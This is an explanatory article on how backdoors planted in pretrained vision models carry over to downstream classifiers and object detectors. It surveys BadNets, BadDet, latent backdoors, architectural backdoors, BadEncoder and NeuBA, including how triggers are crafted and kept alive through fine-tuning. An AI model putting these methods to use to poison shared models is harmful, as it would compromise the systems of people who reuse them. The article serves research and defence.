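# How backdoors planted in pretrained vision models carry over to downstream classification and object detection

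## How vision models are reused and what a backdoor in one is

Computer vision is the part of machine learning that deals with images. Two of its standard tasks are image classification, which assigns a whole image to one class from a fixed list, and object detection, which finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and names it. Neural networks do both tasks, and many people who need one download a network that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own images.

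A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained network that makes it give the output an attacker wants when a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in an image. On other images, the network works as it should. Anyone who adapts the network may inherit the backdoor. In experiments, backdoors have carried over anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending largely on how people adapt the network and what they adapt it to.

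### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output from an image through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those steps. To find good weights, a training algorithm repeatedly runs labelled images through the network, measures the error in the outputs and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that training a large network takes weeks of computation on many processors, while a few hours on a single graphics processor are often enough if the builder starts from existing weights.

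Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the upstream stage, a provider with large resources trains a network on a big general collection such as ImageNet, which holds over a million labelled photographs. In fine-tuning, a user continues the training for their own task, called the downstream task, on a smaller collection, perhaps a few thousand X-rays or pictures of machine parts. This works because much of what a network learns from one set of pictures is useful for others. For example, its early layers typically respond to edges and simple shapes, which occur in nearly every image.

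Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, write the downstream model as one function applied to the output of another:

model(x) = g(f(x))

Here x is the image, f is the backbone (also called the encoder), and g is the head. The backbone turns the image into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the picture contains, and the head turns the features into the answer the task requires. A head trained on ImageNet has one output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it is no use to someone who wants to sort twelve kinds of machine part. That user normally keeps the backbone and replaces the head with a new, untrained one.

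Users then differ in which weights they allow to change.

- With a **frozen backbone**, only g trains, and f stays exactly as downloaded.
- In **partial fine-tuning**, some layers of f stay fixed, usually the early ones, while the later layers train together with g.
- In **full fine-tuning**, every weight in f and g can change, although f starts from its downloaded values and may not move far from them.
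- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of added or selected weights. The best-known method, LoRA, places small trainable matrices beside the existing ones. In one run by Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, the trained weights came to 2.54% of the network.

Users sometimes freeze a pretrained backbone and sometimes fine-tune all of it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents a backbone that Meta trained without human labels and designed to be used frozen across many tasks, including detection. Full fine-tuning works well in other settings. In factory inspection, *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) reports that ImageNet weights did better when the backbone was frozen, while weights derived from DINOv3 did better when the whole backbone was trained. Users therefore choose a method based on accuracy and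 cost, and any effect it has on a backdoor is incidental.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on 10,000 photographs, and an attacker can tamper with them. The attacker takes 100 photographs of stop signs, pastes a small yellow square onto each and changes their labels to "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger. "Speed limit" is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to predict when the trigger is present. The poisoning rate, the share of training images that the attacker has altered or added, is 1%.

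Training on this mixture rewards the network both for recognising ordinary signs and for labelling a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". Gu and colleagues, who built a classifier of this kind with a yellow Post-it note as one of the triggers, explain why a single network can do both. Two networks could do it if one recognised signs, the other detected only the square, and a last layer let the second override the first. An attacker cannot add a second network, because the user fixes the design, but training can find weights that make a single network perform both tasks.

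Developers usually test a classifier before deployment by measuring its accuracy on photographs held back from training. Those photographs contain no yellow squares, so the backdoored classifier scores about as high as a clean one.

Real attacks vary this method. The trigger can be a faint pattern over the whole image or an everyday object, and in clean-label attacks the altered images keep their correct labels. Attackers can also edit a finished model's weights directly, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count as a separate route in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. This distinction matters less for reused models, because whoever publishes the weights may have controlled the data, the training procedure and the final file.

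Reuse complicates the attacker's aim because the downstream task may not have the attacker's target class, such as "speed limit". Gu and colleagues therefore define success loosely in the transfer setting, requiring only that the adapted model answer a triggered image differently from an honestly trained model. An attack that seeks only wrong answers is called untargeted. A targeted attack seeks a particular class, so that class or something close to it must exist in the downstream task.

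### How a detector differs from a classifier

A classifier gives one label per image, even if the image shows several objects. Its head computes a probability for each possible class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. A detector returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Many of the experiments on backdoored detectors use Faster R-CNN, the design that Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, introduced and that *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes as a leading choice where accuracy matters. It works in steps:

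1. The backbone processes the whole image once and produces a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds features for one part of the picture.
2. A small network, the region proposal network, slides across the grid. At every position it evaluates nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes. For each it computes an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object of any class at all, and a correction to the box's edges.
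3. The most promising boxes become proposals. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions and so more than 21,000 reference boxes; Ren and colleagues got strong results with only 300 proposals per image.
4. A second module takes the features inside each proposal, assigns a class or the label "background", and adjusts the box once more.

This last module comes from an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which relied on a separate, slower program for its proposals. Researchers call Faster R-CNN a two-stage detector because it finds regions before it classifies them. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict classes and boxes without proposing regions first. Everything after the feature map belongs to the head g.

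A classifier's head can use a backdoor's trigger and the scene around it together, because both contribute to a single prediction. A detector's head makes separate predictions for hundreds of regions, and a small trigger may occupy only one or two of them. Liu and colleagues argue that the usual way of poisoning a classifier ties the target class to the combination of trigger and background, and only weakly to the trigger itself, which is the part a detector has to put a box around. The regions are not fully separate, however. In the two backbones that Ren and colleagues used, each position the region proposal network examines depends on an area of the image 171 or 228 pixels wide, so a trigger next to an object can still alter the features the head uses for that object.

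### Backdoors in detectors

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, so an attacker has more ways to corrupt its output than a classifier's. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) sets out the types of attack that later work has mostly kept.

In an object generation attack, the trigger makes the detector report an object that is not there. For example, a small pattern on an empty motorway produces a box labelled "person", and a self-driving car brakes. In an object disappearance attack, the trigger makes the detector miss a real object, such as a pedestrian. Chan and colleagues call the class whose objects vanish the "target class"; other versions hide objects of any class. In a misclassification attack, the box stays where it should be, but its label changes to the target class. This attack has a regional form, which relabels only the object that carries the trigger, and a global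 form, in which one trigger in a corner of the picture relabels every object in it.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, point out that disappearance and misclassification are closely related. Most detectors have a "background" label or an equivalent, and an object that receives it is left out of the results. Disappearance is therefore misclassification as background. By the same reasoning, generation is misclassification of background as the target class. This matters for inheritance because a user who changes the list of classes may remove the attacker's target class, but every detector still needs a way to report that no object is present.

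### Measuring the model and the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that a classifier labels correctly. A classifier with a working backdoor can still have high clean accuracy, and attackers aim for both.

The equivalent metric for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for a single class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Some papers compute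 mAP only at an IoU of 0.5. Others, including *CIS-BA* (2025), also report an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which requires tighter boxes and produces lower figures, so an mAP of 50 in one paper and 35 in another may describe equally good detectors.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a targeted attack on a classifier:

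ASR = triggered images assigned to the target class ÷ all triggered images

The formula has a weakness. If the test set includes images that belong to the target class anyway, a model that labels them correctly adds to the attacker's score. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, which leaves those images out and counts only changes that coincide with adding the trigger:

flip rate = images outside the target class that the model puts outside it without the trigger and inside it with the trigger ÷ all images outside the target class

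The two can differ widely. In an invented example, a classifier separates speed-limit signs from stop signs, the target class is "speed limit", and 800 of the 1,000 test images show speed-limit signs.

| True class | Images | Answer "speed limit" without trigger | Answer "speed limit" with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 800 | 790 | 792 |
| Stop | 200 | 10 | 12 |

With the trigger in place, the model labels 804 of 1,000 images "speed limit", an ASR of 80.4%. But 792 of those labels are correct, and the other 12 images are stop signs. If the model already misread 10 of those 12 without the trigger, the trigger changed the answer on only two of the 200 stop signs. That is a flip rate of 1%, so for practical purposes this model has no backdoor. Jin and colleagues measured a similar gap on real microscope slides with only two classes, tumour and no tumour, where one older attack had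 an ASR of 57.02% and a flip rate of 1.89%. The flip rate's denominator also includes images that the model misreads without the trigger, so even a perfect backdoor could reach only 95% in the stop-sign example.

For detectors, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on what is counted. Chan and colleagues measure either the share of triggers that produce a false object or the share of eligible boxes that change class or vanish. *DETOUR* (2026) counts per image. If an attack relabels one of five objects in an image, the ASR is 20% by box, but *DETOUR* counts the whole image as a success because one relabelled box is enough. For disappearance, counting by image is stricter than counting by box. If four of five pedestrians vanish, the ASR is 80% by box, but the image counts as a failure because all five must vanish.

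Detection scores can mislead in other ways. A detector may put two boxes on the same car, one with the false label and one with the true label, and a plain ASR counts this as a success. Dunnett and colleagues add a second metric for how often the true label remains. They also warn against using a drop in mAP as evidence that objects have disappeared, because duplicate or badly placed boxes also lower mAP. A detector that no longer finds any pedestrians would have a perfect disappearance rate with or without a trigger, a problem that *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) notes in its own results.

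### What changes when the weights do

Suppose the user of a model g(f(x)) freezes the backbone f and replaces the head g. A triggered image that enters f in the same form as before then produces exactly the same features. Any part of the attacker's rule that sits in f therefore survives intact, while any part in the old head is discarded with it. The backdoor's effect on the new model depends on how the new head uses those features.

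The new head is trained only on clean images, so it has not been trained to respond to the trigger or to ignore it. Its output on a triggered image depends on how the image's features compare with those of ordinary images. If the backdoor makes f represent a stop sign with a yellow square much as it represents a speed-limit sign, and the new task includes speed-limit signs, the new head will probably classify the stop sign as a speed-limit sign, as the attacker intended. If the new task has no such class, the head has to pick another, which may be an error but not the one the attacker planned. In a detector, the triggered features must also be strong enough within a single region to make the head place a box there or withhold one.

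Once f trains as well, the features may change. The trigger never appears in clean images, so training on them does not directly push the network to remove the rule or to preserve it. However, the weights that carry the rule also help to process ordinary images, and they shift as the network adapts to the new ones. The rule may break or survive largely intact. Partial fine-tuning preserves the triggered features only up to the last fixed layer. LoRA leaves the downloaded matrices unchanged but adds new terms to their output, so the features can change even though the original weights do not.

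## Traffic-sign classifiers retrained on another country's signs

In 2017, Gu and colleagues ran the first test of whether a backdoor survives a change of task. They planted a backdoor in a model trained on American road signs, retrained part of the model on clean pictures of Swedish signs, and checked whether a sticker still caused mistakes. It did, but far less often than before retraining. Two later groups, in 2019 and 2022, also transferred backdoors between models of different countries' road signs, and their results help explain why the effect weakened so much.

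### American signs to Swedish signs

The American model was a complete detector, a Faster R-CNN, though Gu and colleagues sometimes call it a classifier. They trained it on 8,612 photographs in which every sign had a box and was labelled as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. To poison a photograph, they pasted the trigger inside the sign's box and scaled it to the size of the sign. In one version of the attack, they relabelled stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. In another, they gave any sign with the trigger a random wrong label. With a yellow square as the trigger, the detector trained on the random version classified 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, against 86.4% of clean ones. They seem to have transferred this version, since the neurons they later traced into the Swedish model come from it.

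The Swedish collection has five classes, so the old output layer no longer fitted. Gu and colleagues froze the backbone, which consists of convolutional layers that pass small filters across the image. They replaced the classifying part of the head with three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, and trained these from scratch. In the 2019 journal version, they justify the choice as common practice, saying that it gave very good accuracy with little training and that several popular tutorials recommended it. For comparison, they put an American model trained without a backdoor through the same procedure.

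| Swedish class | Change in accuracy with the trigger, honest model (points) | Change in accuracy with the trigger, backdoored model (points) | Extra loss in the backdoored model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | −4.8 | −22.3 | 17.5 |
| Other | −2.4 | −17.2 | 14.8 |
| Information | +2.4 | −11.6 | 14.0 |
| Warning | −17.3 | −22.6 | 5.3 |
| Prohibitory | −4.3 | −8.3 | 4.0 |
| Average | −2.5 | −13.3 | 10.8 |

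On clean signs, the backdoored model averaged 74.9% accuracy and the baseline model, which had no backdoor, averaged 72.7%, so a user who checked accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the backdoored model. Adding the trigger lowered the backdoored model's average by 13.3 points, to 61.6%, and the baseline's by 2.5 points. Any model will misread some signs with the trigger because it is a sticker that hides part of the sign. On warning signs, the baseline lost 17.3 points and the backdoored model lost 22.6, so most of the damage there probably had nothing to do with the backdoor. The backdoor's effect was clearest on mandatory signs, where the baseline lost 4.8 points and the backdoored model lost 22.3.

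These are all untargeted errors, and the experiment gives no evidence that an attacker could have chosen which Swedish class the model reported.

### The neurons that carried the trigger across

Gu and colleagues roughly located the backdoor. In the American model, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. That layer lies just before the point where the user cuts the network. The same neurons fired when the Swedish model received a triggered sign, because nobody had changed the weights that feed them.

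Replacing the old layers removed the link between the trigger neurons and a wrong label. Those neurons barely activate on the clean pictures used to train the new layers, so a triggered sign sends the new layers an unfamiliar signal, which disturbs only some predictions. This would explain why accuracy on triggered signs fell to 61.6%, compared with 1.3% for the American model.

If the signal is merely unfamiliar, a stronger one should do more harm. Gu and colleagues tested this by multiplying the weights that feed the three groups of neurons by a factor k before giving the model to the user.

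| k | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The prediction held, but clean accuracy also fell, which suggests that the trigger neurons are somewhat active on ordinary signs. Beyond k = 50, the difference between clean and triggered accuracy hardly grew, while both kept falling.

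In their abstract, Gu and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of 25%, which appears to come from the strengthened backdoor. At k = 20, the backdoored model classified 45.1% of triggered signs correctly and the clean model 70.2%, a difference of 25.1 percentage points. Without strengthening, the difference was 8.6 points.

Although the American model was a detector, the experiment provides almost no evidence about detection. Gu and colleagues report only class accuracies, which measure the labels their trigger was meant to change. They don't report mAP, how well the boxes fitted, or how many signs the Swedish model missed or falsely detected. Later researchers put triggers of this type into detectors and scored the boxes as well as the labels.

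### A trigger for a class that does not exist yet

A general loss of accuracy is of little use to an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) set out in *Regula Sub-rosa* to make a targeted backdoor survive the change of task. They published the work that same year under the title *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, and the attack is usually called the latent backdoor. They call the shared model the teacher and the adapted model the student.

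Yao and colleagues started from the fact that an ordinary backdoor ties the trigger to a label, and the user discards the labels. In their conference slides, they therefore describe such a backdoor as "wiped out" by transfer learning. That is a fair description of a targeted rule whose target class has gone, but it is too strong for the Swedish experiment, where some damage remained.

The slides illustrate the alternative with a doctoral student who needs her adviser's approval for a thesis. Her department plans to install face recognition built from a public teacher model that recognises celebrities but not the adviser. The student has photographs of him and access to the teacher model before the department downloads it.

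She temporarily adds a class for her adviser to the teacher model. She then trains the model so that any person's picture containing the trigger produces nearly the same features at an inner layer as a real photograph of the adviser. Finally, she restores the original list of celebrities and releases the model. None of its output labels refers to the adviser, so a tool that searches for backdoors label by label has no suspicious label to find.

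Years later the department adds its staff as classes and trains the model on clean photographs. This training teaches the model to associate the adviser's features with the adviser's name, which completes the backdoor because the trigger produces the same features.

### Why the early layers must stay frozen

The argument for survival is short. Let fₖ(x) be the features of image x after the first k layers of the network. The attacker trains the teacher until

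fₖ(any image with the trigger) ≈ fₖ(image of the target)

The student model is h(fₖ(x)), where h is everything above layer k. If the user freezes at least the first k layers, a triggered image and a genuine image of the target produce nearly the same input to h, so h will normally give them the same label. This holds however the user trains h and however much data they use. Good training even helps the attacker, because a student that recognises the target more reliably will also respond to the trigger more reliably.

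Yao and colleagues present this as a lemma, which requires that the frozen layers include the attacker's layer and that the target be one of the student's classes. It is a strong expectation rather than a proof, because the two sets of features are only approximately equal and later layers could in principle magnify the remaining difference. That seldom happened in their main tests.

| Teacher task → student task | Layers retrained | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy from an honest teacher (%) |
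|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 → digits 5–9 | last 1 of 4 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| German signs → US signs | last 2 of 8 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Celebrities' faces → 65 other faces | last 2 of 16 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Celebrities' faces → irises of 520 people | last 1 of 16 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

Yao and colleagues put the trigger on German signs and counted how often the student model, retrained on American signs, classified them as the target class. No test image belonged to that class, so correct answers could not inflate the attack success rate (ASR) and no flip rate is needed. They also report that the trigger worked equally well on the student's own test images.

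The infected models mostly kept their accuracy on clean images, which would help an attacker avoid suspicion, but the face model lost 5.6 percentage points. Yao and colleagues call the infected and clean versions comparable, though a user who tried both teachers would probably have picked the clean one.

The attack's success depended on how well the attacker could capture the target's features. With a single image of the target, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell to 70.1% for the road signs and 46.6% for the digits. The ASR was again 100% when Yao and colleagues used phone pictures of stop signs on American streets instead of images from the student model's own dataset.

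The attacker has to compute a trigger pattern that already pushes the features towards the target, rather than choosing an arbitrary trigger such as a yellow Post-it note. With randomly generated patterns, the attack success rate on road signs stayed below 20%.

The attacker must also guess which classes a future user will add. To raise the chance of a correct guess, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors for several politicians in one teacher model. The attack success rate stayed near 100% for up to three targets and was still 60% for nine.

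### What happens when the user retrains more layers

An attacker would prefer to target a very early layer, because users are more likely to leave early layers unchanged. But the attack by Yao and colleagues worked well only from the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer onwards. Earlier layers produce so many numbers that the training often failed to make the two sets of features match. Yao and colleagues leave open whether an attacker with more data and computing power could do better.

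The attack therefore worked only if the user retrained no more than the last layer or two. An attacker could reasonably expect this in 2019. Yao and colleagues cite tutorials from Google and Facebook that suggested retraining only the final layer. An attacker can also use the model's instructions to recommend which layers to retrain.

To see what happens when the user ignores that advice, they varied the number of frozen layers in the 16-layer face model with the backdoor at layer 14. The ASR was 100% with the first 14 layers frozen. It dropped to 0% as soon as retraining included layer 14, and was also 0% when all 16 layers were retrained.

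The sharp drop is a little surprising, since fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights and may not move them far. One plausible reason is that nothing in the student's training keeps the features of triggered images close to those of the target. Training on real photographs of the target pulls their features away from everyone else's, but the training data contains no triggered images, so the triggered features need not follow. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they plot the effect for only one task and one choice of layer. Other researchers later ran the attack under full fine-tuning to compare it with backdoors designed to withstand full fine-tuning.

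With the same training pictures, the student's clean accuracy fell as more layers were retrained. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a large network trained on few examples learns details peculiar to those examples. They expected most users to have too little data to retrain every layer.

The other remedies tried on the face model were worse. Blurring the input lowered the attack success rate to under 20% only once clean accuracy had fallen below 65%. Fine-pruning, which removes little-used neurons and then retrains the rest, left clean accuracy below 11.5%.

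### German signs to Belgian signs

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of backdoor under the same retraining in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. The attacker's model classified German road signs, and the user fine-tuned its weights on a smaller Belgian collection of 3,158 images. Unlike Gu and colleagues, they do not mention freezing any layers. They kept the new task similar to the original by choosing ten classes of sign that exist in both countries.

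The model learned the first backdoor, BadNets, from poisoned images. The attacker made the second, a handcrafted backdoor, by directly editing the weights of a trained model. The third was in the network's architecture, which fixes the operations the network performs and how they connect. All three were untargeted. Each was measured by accuracy on images with a small checkerboard in one corner, where low accuracy means the backdoor still works.

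During fine-tuning, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, the handcrafted one disappeared after a single epoch (one pass through the training images), and the architectural one remained.

The backdoor's gradual decline is consistent with the Swedish result. Gu and colleagues froze the layers that held the trigger neurons, so those neurons could not change. Here they could change, and ordinary training gradually removed the backdoor even though it never included a triggered picture. The comparison is loose because the networks and measurements differ, but it suggests that a learned backdoor doesn't always disappear as soon as its layer becomes trainable, the way the latent backdoor in the face model did.

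Bober-Irizar and colleagues do not explain why the handcrafted backdoor disappeared so quickly. One possible reason is that the edited weights hurt performance on clean images, so further training would tend to change them. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best handcrafted model had a clean accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 81.2% for the best BadNets model and 81.4% for a model with no backdoor.

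### Why retraining cannot remove a path in the architecture

Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a second route to the network, which leads from the raw image straight to a point near the end of the backbone. With t for the extra route, the usual g(f(x)) becomes

model(x) = g(f(x) + t(x))

The route t is fixed arithmetic with no trainable weights. Its output is close to zero on ordinary images, so the network trains and performs much as it would without t. When the checkerboard appears, t produces very large numbers that overwhelm the features from f. The route has to start from the raw image because the attacker cannot know what the user's training will do to the layers in between.

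Fine-tuning changes the weights in f and g but not the operations the network performs, so t survives any amount of it. g could still learn to compensate for t, for instance by computing the same signal and subtracting it, but only if t fires during training. An early version of t was vulnerable to this because it reacted to any small white patch. Switching to a checkerboard made accidental firing much rarer.

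Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an automated search to look for backdoored architectures. The ones they found had only a weak effect, and in nearly every case the network unlearned the backdoor within a few epochs, which further supports the point about trainable weights.

The architectural backdoor survived even when Bober-Irizar and colleagues reset all the networks' weights to random values and retrained them on photographs of twelve celebrities. The BadNets and handcrafted backdoors disappeared because they are stored in the weights. In the network with the architectural backdoor, the checkerboard trigger cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. In their illustrated example, the model labelled every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

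The attacker controls the size of the disturbance that the trigger causes but not the weights that turn it into a label, so the class the model predicts depends on the user's training. That class can change as training proceeds. During fine-tuning on Belgian signs, accuracy on triggered images occasionally jumped because the model had switched from predicting one class for all of them to predicting another. Accuracy rises when the new class is more common among those images, so a jump does not mean that the backdoor is weakening.

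An attacker who wanted to target a chosen class would need either several triggers or a design that treats the output classes differently. Bober-Irizar and colleagues discuss both options but built neither.

This kind of backdoor also requires the user to adopt the attacker's version of the network, for example by copying its code from a public project. Anyone who inspects the design can see the extra connection, and loading the downloaded weights into a trusted copy of the standard architecture removes it.

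## General-purpose image encoders reused for new classifiers

In the latent backdoor attack of Yao and colleagues, the attacker started with a classifier of celebrity faces and temporarily added one more person to its classes. Many shared backbones have no list of classes, because their developers train them on unlabelled images and publish only the backbone, usually called an "image encoder", for other people to build classifiers on. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers published four attacks that work on encoders without using the encoder's class labels. The attacks differ in what the attacker has to control and in how well the backdoor withstands full fine-tuning. In their image experiments, researchers tested all four only on classification, so the results give no direct evidence about object detectors.

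Contrastive learning is a common way to train an image encoder without labels. The training algorithm takes two random crops of the same picture and adjusts the encoder's weights to make their features more alike, and the features of different pictures less alike. Pictures of trucks still end up with similar features, even though none of them are labelled as trucks. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions, adds a second encoder for text and makes the features of each image more like those of its own caption.

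### How a trigger reaches a class without a label

Most attacks on encoders depend on feature matching, the idea behind the latent backdoor. The attacker picks a reference image of the target class, for instance a photograph of a truck, and trains the encoder to give any picture with the trigger nearly the same features as that image. A classifier head that later learns to recognise trucks will also label triggered pictures as trucks.

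An invented example with two features, a and b, shows the arithmetic. Trucks have features around (4, 1) and ships around (1, 4). The user trains a linear head, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

truck score = 2a − b

ship score = 2b − a

The higher score wins.

| Image | Encoder | Features (a, b) | Truck score | Ship score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck used as reference | either | (4, 1) | 7 | −2 | truck |
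| Ship | either | (1, 4) | −2 | 7 | ship |
| Ship with trigger | clean | (1.2, 3.8) | −1.4 | 6.4 | ship |
| Ship with trigger | backdoored | (3.9, 1.1) | 6.7 | −1.7 | truck |

The head is the same in every row, and its training was honest. Only the features of the triggered ship have moved.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of this shift in a real encoder using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For 1,024 random photographs, the average similarity between pictures in a clean encoder was 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99, which means the encoder had almost stopped distinguishing one picture from another.

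### BadEncoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) described the first backdoor attack on encoders trained without labels. The attacker either provides the encoder or downloads a clean one, alters it and republishes it. They control the encoder's weights but have no access to the user's data or training. They need a reference image and a set of unlabelled images. The latent backdoor, by contrast, needs labelled examples of the target class and other classes, and it had a lower attack success rate (ASR) when Jia and colleagues adapted it to the same encoders.

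The training objective has three aims:

- Triggered pictures should have features like those of the reference image.
- The reference image should keep the features it had in the clean encoder, so that a future head still recognises it.
- Clean pictures should also keep their old features, so that accuracy does not suffer.

Jia and colleagues removed each of the attack's three aims in turn. With all three, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.73% in their standard test. It fell to 9.48% without the first and 59.15% without the second. This kind of backdoor also depends on the encoder still working well on ordinary images. Without the third aim, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 50%, and the ASR fell to 9.09% because the weakened classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

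Most tests used a frozen encoder with a small neural network trained on top as the head. CLIP was also tested as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no training. It compares an image's features with those of sentences such as "A photo of a truck" and picks the class whose sentence matches best. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three downstream tasks, with the rate for the same trigger on a clean encoder in brackets.

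| Encoder and head | German road signs | House numbers | Everyday objects (STL-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder, trained head | 98.64% (2.79%) | 99.14% (37.53%) | 99.73% (10.38%) |
| Google's ImageNet encoder, trained head | 98.93% (5.47%) | 99.93% (32.28%) | 99.99% (10.24%) |
| CLIP, trained head | 99.33% (5.37%) | 99.99% (20.79%) | 99.81% (10.00%) |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 99.82% (1.96%) | 100.00% (53.55%) | 99.96% (10.08%) |

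The bracketed figures can be high because this ASR includes test images that already belong to the target class. For the trained heads, the target in the house-number dataset was the digit one, which is the most common digit in that set. The gap between the two figures is still large in every case.

Two of the zero-shot results matter less than they seem to because CLIP was too inaccurate on those tasks to be useful. Without further training, it correctly classified only 29.83% of clean road signs and 11.73% of clean house numbers. It was useful on everyday objects, where the backdoor lowered its clean accuracy from 94.60% to 92.80%.

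With trained heads, the backdoored encoders' accuracy on clean images was mostly within one percentage point of the clean encoder's. On house numbers, the small backdoored encoder scored about ten points higher than the clean one, so a user who tried both would have preferred it. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve its features for these cluttered pictures.

The attacker does not need the original pretraining images. When Jia and colleagues planted the backdoor using photographs of food, the attack success rate was 93.27% on road signs, 84.80% on house numbers and 98.15% on everyday objects.

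These results are from 2021 and cover the easiest case for the attacker, in which the encoder is frozen. Researchers later repeated the attack under full fine-tuning, where it was much less effective, and others tried it in object detectors.

### The wrong photograph of a truck

The attack's success also depends heavily on the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks from the internet, which gave attack success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The downstream classifier recognised the first as a truck but misclassified the other two.

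In the two-feature example, suppose the reference truck has an unusual shape and its features are (2, 3). Its truck score is 1 and its ship score is 4, so the head classifies it as a ship. Even if the attacker matches these features perfectly, the head will classify every triggered picture as a ship too.

This probably happened with the third photograph. About a tenth of the test pictures showed trucks, so a trigger with no effect would have scored about 10%, as this one did on the clean encoder. A score of 0.23% means the classifier put nearly all the real trucks with the trigger into other classes. The trigger was still changing the features, but the classifier assigned the altered images to the wrong class.

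The remedy is to use several reference images, which takes little extra effort. When Jia and colleagues used all three photographs together, the attack success rate was 99.24%, because the attack needs only one reference image to be recognised correctly.

### When the new task has no such class

Like the latent backdoor, a targeted attack on an encoder works only if the user's classifier includes the target class. The user can give the class a different name, as long as the classification head assigns images like the reference image to it.

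Suppose a second user of the backdoored encoder wants to separate ships from deer, and deer have features around (1, −4). A head that has learned this task might compute:

ship score = b

deer score = −b

The classifier gives a triggered picture with features (3.9, 1.1) a ship score of 1.1 and a deer score of −1.1. It labels every deer picture with the trigger as a ship. If the features of deer had been closer to those of trucks, it might have labeled the picture "deer".

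Feng and colleagues trained three classifiers, for house numbers, road signs and everyday objects, on a backdoored encoder whose reference image was a house number showing the digit one. The attack success rate was 100% for house numbers. They list no rate for the other two tasks, because neither has a class for the digit one. Two tools that scan finished classifiers for backdoors flagged only the house-number classifier, although all three contained the same backdoored encoder.

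An attacker can plant several triggers to raise the chance that one works. Jia and colleagues put three into one encoder, each aimed at a different downstream task, and reached attack success rates of 93.35%, 100% and 100%. They still had to choose those tasks and target classes in advance.

### NeuBA: fixed features instead of a reference image

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, avoided this choice with a neuron-level backdoor attack called NeuBA. The attacker controls pretraining and adds a second task, which trains the encoder to output a fixed list of numbers, chosen by the attacker, whenever a trigger appears. The attacker uses several triggers and sets their lists far apart, hoping that a classification head added later will assign them to different classes.

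The invented encoder shows why this can work without any knowledge of the task. Suppose one trigger always produces (5, −5) and another always produces (−5, 5). The head for trucks and ships classifies the first as a truck and the second as a ship, and the head for deer and ships classifies the first as a deer and the second as a ship, so the same two triggers cover both classes in both tasks.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of pretrained network on clean pictures for three two-class tasks: organic against recyclable waste, cats against dogs, and one road sign against another. They used six triggers and reported the best attack success rate for each class, rather than the rate for one trigger fixed beforehand. That rate was 100% for every class in both kinds of network.

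The attacker no longer controls which label a trigger produces. The label depends on the random starting weights of the user's classification head, so it can change when the user repeats the same training. The attacker can learn the label only by trying the trigger on the finished model, which requires some access to it.

NeuBA is also hard to apply to a task with more classes than triggers. Even with enough triggers, an attacker may be unable to target some classes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, plotted the features of a ten-class task and found that none of NeuBA's fixed points fell in the region for dogs, whereas dog photographs from the internet did.

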